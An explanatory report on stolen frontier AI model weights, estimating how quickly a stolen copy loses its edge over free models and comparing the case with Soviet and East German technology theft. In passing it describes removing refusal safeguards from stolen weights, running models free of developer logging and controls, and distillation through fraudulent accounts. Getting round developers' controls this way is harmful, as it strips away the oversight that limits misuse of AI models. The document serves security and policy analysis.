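# Stolen frontier model weights: a copy that ages, or the means to build the next model

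## What does a thief have after copying a frontier model's weights?

An AI language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training and stores in a file. Anyone with the file can run the model. Most leading developers therefore keep their files secret, and legislators in the United States have begun to treat the copying of one by a foreign state or criminal group as a national security risk. The concern is mainly about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, including models that a developer still uses only in-house.

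There are two views of what the thief gains. One is that the copy loses its strategic value within months, because the developer keeps improving its models while the copy stays the same. The other is that the thief can use the copy to build its successors, because a model good enough at AI research can do that research for the thief as it does for the developer. One theft could then erase a lead that took years to build. Which view is closer to the truth depends first on what the stolen file contains and what it lacks.

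### How training makes the file, and why running it is cheap

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions in which the weights are the fixed factors, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction was from the actual next token, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

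A later stage, post-training, further adjusts the same weights using narrower material, such as worked solutions, human judgments of good and bad answers, and tasks that a program can grade. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability gains increasingly come from post-training techniques. Running the finished model to get output is called inference, and it uses the same function with the weights fixed.

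Suppose a developer trains a model on ten trillion tokens. Each token takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in inference, because the software runs the model forward and then works back through it to find the corrections. Training then takes about as much computation as writing 30 trillion tokens, or 30 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A model that reasons at length before it answers may use twenty times as many tokens per answer, but the same computation would still produce more than a billion answers. The developer has also paid for failed runs, experiments, data and salaries. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) at hundreds of millions of dollars.

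The thief does not pay for training. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) reproduces a passage in which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, give this as a reason to single out weights for protection. They write that weights are the product of computing power, data and algorithmic work, and that in some cases, though not all, whoever acquires them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

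A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. To run it, the thief has to load that terabyte into the memory of AI chips. An Nvidia H100, a common chip of the 2023 generation, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy needs at least 13 of them, while a developer trains on tens of thousands. The cost of inference grows with use. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and serving them takes an enormous amount of hardware. A thief has no such customers to serve, but running thousands of copies to do research would also be expensive.

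### What the thief can do at once, and what is missing

The thief can run the model without an account, a usage limit or an observer. A developer that sells access to a closed model passes every request through its own computers, where it can log the request, refuse it or shut the customer out. The weights don't include these controls. Post-training does build some safeguards into the weights by adjusting the model to refuse certain requests, but Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors could remove these from a stolen model. They add that such actors face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that now give companies a reason to be careful.

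The thief can then adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a modest amount of new material. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training run and can fit a general model to a particular language or kind of software. The thief can also copy the weights to any number of machines and give them to others, and the developer cannot recall them. When the developer fixes a flaw or restricts a dangerous ability in the version its customers use, the stolen copy stays the same.

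*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, points out that a thief can take a model its developer has trained but not yet deployed. That thief starts with a model ahead of any on the market.

To use the weights, the thief also needs a description of the network's architecture (how the multiplications fit together), the table that converts text into tokens, and software to run the model. The layout of the numbers in the file reveals part of the architecture, and good general-purpose software for running models is free. But a thief who has only the weights of a model with an unusual design may need skilled engineers and a few weeks to get it working.

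A thief who copies the weights leaves behind nearly everything used to produce them. The table lists the main missing items and whether a stolen model that could do AI research might make up for each one.

| What stays with the developer | What the developer uses it for | Could a stolen model that does AI research replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Running one training job across thousands of chips and recovering when some fail | Largely, by writing new code, which the thief must then test at scale |
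| Training data | Filtered text, worked problems and practice tasks | In part, by filtering public text and generating new practice material |
| Results of past experiments | Knowing which ideas worked, and which failed at large scale | Only by running experiments again |
| Research staff | Choosing the next experiment and interpreting the last one | This is the point in dispute |
| Later versions of the model | Staying at the frontier after the theft | Only by building an equivalent |
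| Computing power | All of the above, and inference | No |

The thief has the model as it was on the day it was copied, without the developer's later improvements. The developer still has the development pipeline: the methods, code, data and computing power it uses to produce the next model, and the people or AI systems that do the research.

According to *Certified Safe*, gaining access to the weights "is functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is right for using the model, apart from the engineering needed to run it. It is true for building the next model only if the entries in the last column of the table favour the thief. People who doubt that current models can do much research will conclude that the thief is stuck with the snapshot, while people who think they can, or soon will, will conclude that the thief can rebuild most of the pipeline, except for the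 computing power, which no model can supply.

Computing power limits what a thief can get from the copied weights, even just by running them. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains on hard reasoning tasks when a model can compute for longer before giving a final answer, so a thief with few chips gets less out of the same weights than the developer does.

### Other things that people call theft

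In public debate, people use the word "theft" for several acts that give the taker very different things. One is the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power. An employee can carry them in memory to a new employer, and a few pages of notes may hold the important ones. The new owner must still find chips and data and train a model before he has anything to run, but he can use the same insights again for the model after that. Stolen weights are useful on the day of the theft, but how much they help with the next model depends on how much of the method an expert can work out from the file, which is an open question.

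Distillation lets a company reproduce some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The company opens accounts with the model's developer, collects a large number of the model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has accused three Chinese firms of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A developer that notices can close the accounts, but it cannot cut off access to a stolen copy of the weights.

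Much of what politicians say about stolen AI concerns distillation. A House bill of April 2026 is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, but the draft targets "query-and-copy" techniques, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models". Neither document is evidence that anyone has copied a frontier model's weights.

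Criminals also steal access to models that stay on the owner's computers. In one case that Google's researchers investigated, a thief with stolen access keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in costs, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Such a thief can use a model up to the account's limits, but loses all access when the victim revokes the keys.

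### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented instance of weight theft. Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023, copies of Meta's first Llama model spread over public file-sharing networks, though Meta had given the model only to researchers who applied for it.

Developers can't count on noticing a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which the United States attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the intruders had access to the software company's systems for over a year before anyone discovered them in December 2020.

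The leading developers do not claim that they could keep such an intruder out. RAND grades developers from 1 to 5 by how capable an attacker they can withstand, with 5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify this. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its defences were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. So the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

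The nearest thing to a confirmed case in 2026 involved Fireworks AI, which runs open models (those whose weights anyone can download) and sells access to them. The company suffered two intrusions in October. Its own investigation found that the first had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's reading of the company's bulletins, gives the last item as incomplete model weights. Inc. Russia reported that the data exposed in the second intrusion included model weights, and did not describe them as incomplete.

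Given Fireworks' business, the files were probably open-weight models that customers had adapted. Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. If so, the weights may have been incidental. The case shows that intruders can reach model files at a large AI company, but it offers little evidence of what a frontier model would be worth to a state.

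In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published nine letters in which members of Congress asked technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats they detect.

In autumn 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper reported the letter in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.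 Alper also wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known. This is a looser claim than that of Bengio and colleagues, and the two are compatible only if the cases are unconfirmed, happened after 2025, or were leaks like Llama's.

Khanna gave two reasons for his concern, and they need different evidence. He wrote that a hostile non-state group with an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity. That depends on what someone can do with the copied weights alone. He also wrote that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. He would be right in one sense on the day of the theft, because the best model in Chinese hands would equal the stolen one. Whether China would still be level six months later depends on how fast the developer builds better models and how much of the developer's pipeline China can rebuild from the copy.

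## How quickly does a stolen model lose its edge?

AI developers release better models every few weeks. Other companies follow some months behind, and several of them publish their weights for anyone to download. The ageing argument is that a few months after copying the best model in the world, a thief could download one just as good for free, and the stolen copy would then be worth no more than the free one.

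Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights add little to what a buyer already has if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. A thief might still ask another government for $100 million or more. He also doesn't expect a thief to earn much by selling access, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices, and a developer that lost an unreleased model could win customers back by releasing its best one. He makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research. Banerjee says he wrote the post in about an hour, and the "couple months" lag is an assumption.

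### What the theft adds

The value of the theft depends on how far the stolen copy is ahead of the best model the thief would have had without it. A state whose own best model is six months behind the copy gains six months by stealing it, and a rival company one month behind gains one. Comparing the copy with the developer's newest model gives the distance between thief and developer, but the thief would have trailed the developer anyway.

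Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since September 2024 the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month. We write g for this monthly pace and L for the thief's lag in months.

Suppose the best model scores F on the day of the theft. After t months the frontier has reached F + g × t. The copy still scores F. Without the theft, the thief would have had a model as good as the frontier was L months earlier, which scores F + g × (t − L). Subtracting this from F gives the gain from the theft:

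gain after t months = g × (L − t)

After L months the result would be negative, but by then the thief uses the better model, so the gain is zero. With a lag of six months, the gain is 7 points at first, 3.5 after three months, and zero after six. Seven points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026.

If the stolen model is U months ahead of anything on the market, L + U replaces L in the formula. A thief who steals a model three months before its release starts with a gain of 10.5 points and keeps some advantage for nine months. Without that head start, a thief who needs two months to get the model running starts with a gain of 4.7 points and has only four useful months left. The delay removes more than half of the total gain over the period of use, because the gain is largest in the first months.

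| Thief's position | Gain on first use (ECI points) | Gain three months after the theft | Months of use before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of 4 months | 4.7 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Lag of 6 months | 7.0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Lag of 8 months | 9.3 | 5.8 | 8 |
| Lag of 6 months, model stolen 3 months before release | 10.5 | 7.0 | 9 |
| Lag of 6 months, 2 months' delay before use | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Lag of 6 months, model stolen 3 months before release, 2 months' delay | 8.2 | 7.0 | 7 |

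If a model is already on sale, a thief can often open an account with the developer and use the model itself, within the developer's limits. This is a closer substitute for the stolen copy than an open-weight model. For ordinary work, stealing a released model therefore adds almost nothing, even on the first day. The thief gains only freedom from the developer's controls, so the formula overstates the gain for a thief who does not need that freedom.

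Epoch AI estimates that a leading model stays in first place for a median of about seven weeks. The scores it published in May 2026 fit this, with a new model taking first place at least six times between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. But the frontier moves by only about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in any one model's score. A stolen model that has just dropped to second place therefore keeps nearly all of its edge.

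### How far behind the free models are

The gain depends mostly on L, which researchers have measured in several ways. Epoch AI estimated the lag of open-weight models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. To judge significance, Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months, compared with three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate.

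The headline lag of four months counts an open model as level if it wins one time in twenty, which is a generous definition. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch also measured the gap in points, which doesn't depend on how "level" is defined, and found an average of 8, with a likely range of 7 to 11. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8. Six or seven months therefore fits the formula better than four.

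Epoch's researchers give two reasons why even these numbers may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased models.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, found evidence for the first reason when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. It used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. CAISI then found the abilities that best explained the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself had reported, it looked about two months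 behind.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 100%. A test can no longer show any lag when every leading model scores close to 100%. In PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, models rewrite a software tool in another programming language. DeepSeek scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 78%.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the method, as GLM-5.2 shows. The Chinese company Z.ai released it with open weights on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched a closed model 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of test results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its skill at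 cyberattacks similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked only at cyberattacks. The first test gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that take an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months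 older.

UK AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the simulated network less weight than the separate tasks because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall there for lack of long-range planning rather than hacking skill. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far.

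The lag did not keep shrinking in later figures. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyberattacks as of 16 October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. A September test of visual reasoning, which used photographs of furniture assembly, put open-weight models about seven months behind. These tests differ from UK AISI's, so they do not establish that the lag grew, but they also do not support Banerjee's figure of a couple of months.

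### The distance between the United States and China

Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so for a Chinese thief the lag of open-weight models is nearly the same as the lag of Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best American model by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, counting two models as equal if their scores were within one point. The lag ranged from 4 months to 14, the time it took a Chinese model to beat GPT-4.

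Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published in July after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, reported that American policymakers had worked with estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. It suggested that this lead might have collapsed, partly because Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena, which ranks models by users' votes for the answers they prefer. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. Users' preferences are weak evidence of whether a model can do the long technical work for which a state would want a stolen one.

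Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index found the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. A small percentage can hide a large gap, because it depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, 8 points out of 158 is 5%, but frontier models take more than half a year to gain them.

People can count the lag in several ways even when they agree on the scores. The follower's score usually falls between those of two older frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that counting from the weaker one overstates the lag and counting from the stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's models and measure the distance in months between the lines, but concedes that this hides sudden changes of pace.

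### How long past copies would have lasted

Most of these figures count back from today's best free model to when the frontier was last at that level. A thief needs to know how long it will take a free model to match the one he copies today. The post *How far behind are open models?* discusses this difference using the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. The free DeepSeek R1 reached the same threshold 4.3 months later, so a copy of o1-preview taken on its release day would have kept its advantage for about that long.

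Other models would have kept a thief ahead for longer. GPT-4 would have kept a Chinese thief ahead of every Chinese model for 14 months. In Epoch's May 2026 scores, OpenAI's o3 stayed ahead for nine months, from its release in April 2025 until Moonshot's free Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. GPT-5 stayed ahead for about eight months, until the next Kimi model passed it.

How long the advantage lasts also depends on when the model is stolen. Someone who copied o3 just before GPT-5 came out would have had less than six months of advantage instead of nine. OpenAI presented an early version of o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing the finished model. If that version was already as good, a copy stolen then would have kept its advantage for 13 months.

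These are only a few cases, and the index's scores change over time. In October 2025 Epoch described o3 and GPT-5 as about 7 points apart, but in its May 2026 scores they are less than 3 points apart. Still, the record fits a useful life of six to nine months better than one of two or three.

### Will free models keep following?

In the formula, the thief's alternative improves as fast as the frontier. If it improves more slowly, the gain lasts longer, however fast the developer moves ahead. A thief who starts with a gain of 7 points loses it in six months if free models improve by 14 points a year, and in a year if they improve by 7.

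Epoch AI found that the pace of frontier progress rose by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers began to train models to reason at length. If a similar change happened and followers could not copy it at once, models stolen just after it would keep their edge for longer. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Epoch's October figure does not settle this, because six or seven months before October is March or April, about when the jumps came.

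Followers also depend on the frontier more directly, through distillation, which means training on the outputs of leading models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and new fraudulent accounts appeared within hours of a ban. How much this improved their models is hard to measure from outside. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 did much worse at cyberattacks than the leading American models. If developers found a way to stop distillation, free models would probably follow more slowly, and stolen weights would become more valuable.

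Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Chinese companies have still kept within months of the frontier, but China's shortage of computing power could matter more if the next models need much more of it than the last.

How quickly a stolen model loses its edge also depends on whether companies keep publishing weights. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek release theirs because it suits their business, and they could stop. Alibaba offered its large Qwen3-Max only as a paid service, though it publishes the weights of many other models. A Chinese thief might still get access to an unpublished Chinese model, but a thief elsewhere would lose the free alternative.

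### Models that the public has not seen

All the measured lags are lags behind released models. No outsider has measured how far the best internal models are ahead of these, and each month of that lead adds a month to the useful life of a stolen copy. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Delaying a release can protect the public from misuse, but it also gives thieves more time to steal the model before it comes out.

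The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, published before the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, argues that the United States should worry about losing these internal models rather than the public ones. Its examples include specialised models that a developer builds to automate research or produce training data, and may never sell. The formula works poorly for these models, since free models may take much longer to match a specialised model than a general one.

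Holding models back can also lengthen L, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query and so may take longer to reach its level. A long internal delay could therefore raise both numbers that determine what the theft is worth.

Banerjee argues that developers would probably tighten their security after a theft, so a thief may get only one good chance, though he would not be surprised if there were many. With only one chance, a patient thief would wait for the unreleased model most useful for research instead of taking one that free models will soon match.

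### When the thief's own work changes

The formula also assumes that the theft doesn't affect the thief's own programme, but it could slow that programme down or speed it up. Running the copy takes chips and engineers that would otherwise work on the thief's own models, which is a serious drawback for a country short of chips. But the thief can also distil from the weights without opening fake accounts, and can collect as many answers as the available chips will produce. The Cipher Brief piece describes Chinese companies using stolen internal models in this way to train smaller, cheaper ones. If the thief's next model is better as a result, some of the gain remains after free models have overtaken the copy.

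The thief can also improve the copy. If further post-training adds half a point a month, the gain shrinks by 0.67 points a month instead of 1.17, and a 7-point gain lasts ten and a half months instead of six. If the thief matched the developer's pace of 1.17 points a month, the gain would not shrink, and a thief who could use the model to speed up their own research might reach that pace.

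## What happened when states copied technology that kept advancing?

Historians and economists have studied what states gained by stealing technology from one another, and their work allows a test of the ageing argument. If the argument is right, a stolen copy should have kept its value where the original remained good enough, and lost it where the owner kept improving on the original. The Soviet Union provides an example of each case. Its agents obtained the design of the atomic bomb, and its engineers copied American computers and chips for about twenty years.

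### A bomb design that stayed useful

Several people in the American bomb project passed its secrets to Moscow in the 1940s, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Another, Theodore Hall, was 19 when he gave away the method of implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with conventional explosives, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account. Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test.

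Any estimate of how much time spies saved the Soviet bomb project is a judgment, because nobody can rerun the project without them. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, believes that the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). According to the MiGFlug account, historians accept a figure of one to two years. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote to a Communist Party official that espionage had let his researchers skip many laborious stages.

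The spies could not supply the explosive itself. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. These materials are fissile, meaning they can sustain a chain reaction, and a country must make them in large plants. The Soviet Union had to build an experimental reactor, a reactor to produce plutonium, a plant to extract it, enrichment works and a supply of uranium, all covered in the book reviewed in Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Moscow had a description of the implosion bomb by the summer of 1945, but the production reactor did not start until June 1948, so for three years the Soviet Union had almost no fissile material to use in the design. Hundreds of thousands of prisoners worked in the uranium mines and elsewhere in the programme, according to the Kirkus review of Holloway's book.

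Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American officials had to plan around the length of their nuclear monopoly, which they greatly overestimated. Weeks before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, almost four years too late. Even if espionage saved the Soviet Union two years, about half of that error had another cause, probably underestimating how fast the country could build the plants.

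The United States went on to build far more powerful weapons and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but the stolen design kept its value because a bomb of 1945 could still destroy a city in 1955. Copying also did not stop Soviet physicists from inventing. The Kirkus review describes the Soviet hydrogen bomb as largely home-grown.

For AI, the closest counterpart to fissile material is computing power, which a thief cannot copy either. But a thief who already has enough chips can soon use stolen weights, whereas a bomb design was useless until the plants that made the fissile material were ready. The weights also don't get used up, while every bomb needs its own plutonium. A thief who wants to train the next model is in a position closer to the Soviet one.

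### Soviet copies of Western computers

In the mid-1960s, Soviet institutes in Moscow, Minsk, Penza, Yerevan and Kyiv were developing their own computers, most of which could not run one another's programs. IBM had just introduced the System/360, a family of machines from small to large that all ran the same software. V. K. Levin, who led the Soviet pilot project for a similar family, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that planners chose to reproduce IBM's because Soviet software was at an early stage and nobody was seriously trying to write an operating system comparable to IBM's. IBM's documentation was also unusually complete, and many ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translations of its manuals. In January 1967 a commission concluded that the engineers should reproduce the System/360's structure exactly,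 so that programs written for IBM's machines would run on theirs.

Much of this was legal, but according to TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing*, the project also obtained plans and some hardware through espionage, with help from the KGB.

The Soviet Union hoped that following IBM would save time and money, but the resulting Ryad series fell at least three years behind schedule, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares when each side first delivered equivalent machines. The first Ryad generation copied IBM's System/360 and the second copied its successor, the System/370. Each arrived seven to eight years after the original, and the report adds about four years to account for quantity, quality and price. Smaller machines took less time to copy, with a lag of three to five years for the PDP-11 minicomputers of Digital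 Equipment Corporation, another American firm. The Soviet version of Intel's 8086 chip followed the original by about six years.

The two Ryad generations show how a copier can succeed every time and never catch up. A copier who starts when the original appears and takes seven years to reproduce it will always have a new machine with a seven-year-old design. How far behind that leaves him depends on how fast the industry advances. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so seven years meant a factor of about eleven in transistor count.

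The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying American chips left the Soviet Union behind. In an article published by Tufts University, he describes a Soviet exchange student who came home from Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments integrated circuit in his luggage. The official in charge of Soviet microelectronics told him to "copy it one-for-one, without any deviations". Soviet factories had chipmaking tools that measured in inches, to make American chips easier to reproduce. Miller told Freethink for *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* that the copying worked, but the Soviets still fell behind because Silicon Valley moved so fast. He also said that American firms had a vast civilian market, and its scale paid for research.

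Manufacturers also learned to make chips well by making them in large numbers. American manufacturers credited much of their progress to large production runs, which quickly exposed the steps that ruined chips. Copying a chip did not provide this experience. CIA analysts cited an estimate that companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

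Even a complete factory could be out of date on delivery. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a plant from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. The company handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976, the same year it stopped making the product. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of capacity. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals.

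The military consequences lasted for decades. According to the summary of a 2021 talk Miller gave at the Hoover Institution, the Soviet Union matched American missiles and warheads but not their accuracy, because it struggled to make the tiny circuits that guided them.

### What copying did to Soviet research

Copying also changed what Soviet engineers worked on. TechRadar reports that in the 1960s the authorities ordered computer scientists to copy IBM instead of trying to surpass the West from scratch. Levin describes the Nairi-3, a computer from Yerevan whose original design could not run other machines' programs. Few customers could use it, so after 1975 its developers replaced it with a model similar to the PDP-11. Once customers had collected programs for American-style machines, the next Soviet machine had to be American-style too, and its designers had to wait for IBM's next design.

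It is harder to say how much of the lag came from copying. The CIA's analysts gave many reasons for it, including central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas and poor coordination between designers and factories, but did not list copying. They also described the Elbrus, a much more independent design from a Moscow institute that had been sceptical of the System/360. They did not expect it to yield a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, at least nine years after the first American one reached a customer in 1976. That lag is longer than Ryad's. The comparison is imperfect because Elbrus was a far more ambitious machine and its builders relied on the same weak chip industry, but it suggests that Soviet computing would have trailed even without copying. Levin still thinks the choice of IBM was reasonable, partly because the European manufacturers that the planners had considered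 later fell behind IBM as well.

### East Germany's espionage, measured

Economists have measured the effect of copying more precisely in East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies and recorded what they sent in a database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses this database to compare the flow of stolen information with each industry's growth.

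The database holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with a date, a source and a list of keywords. Glitz and Meyersson matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors, which let them assign 151,627 of the items to a sector. About two thirds of these concerned computers and electronics. They calculated each sector's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. For every three-year period, they tested whether the gap with West Germany narrowed more in sectors that had received more information, relative to their output, in the preceding three years. They controlled for the size of the initial gap, patent applications on both sides (a stand-in for each country's own research), lasting differences between sectors, and changes over time that all sectors shared.

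A sector's gap shrank by 6.9 percentage points more if it received one standard deviation more information. The Stasi may have aimed its spies at industries that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the estimate using only variation that came from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had recruited before it could know how industries would develop. They found a larger effect. They also checked 18 other developed countries that had received none of the stolen information and found no comparable narrowing of their gaps with West Germany.

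The table gives East German productivity as a share of West Germany's, converted from the gaps that Glitz and Meyersson calculated. The last column shows their simulation of an East Germany that had no spies and did more research of its own.

| Sector | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sectors | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Computers and electronics | 21% | 19% | 15% |

Electronics was the main target of East German espionage and also the fastest-moving field. East Germany lost ground there despite the spying, but would have lost much more without it. This only partly supports the argument that a stolen copy ages, because the spying slowed the decline for as long as it brought in new information.

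The size of the overall effect of espionage is less certain than its direction. The final version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's. The simulation in the 2017 version implies a loss of about 6%.

Most of the information was probably of little use. The gains came mainly from the 2.8% of graded items that the Stasi's evaluators rated "very valuable". They were also largest in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the widest gaps, Glitz and Meyersson found no statistically significant effect. They attribute this to engineers needing a certain level of skill before they can use what others know. The Soviet Union may have lacked that skill in many fields, since its stolen technology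 often led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

Espionage also reduced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents in the following years, while West German patenting did not change. In the 2017 simulations, this lost research offset about a quarter of the gains from espionage. In a press article reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a strategy for becoming a world leader.

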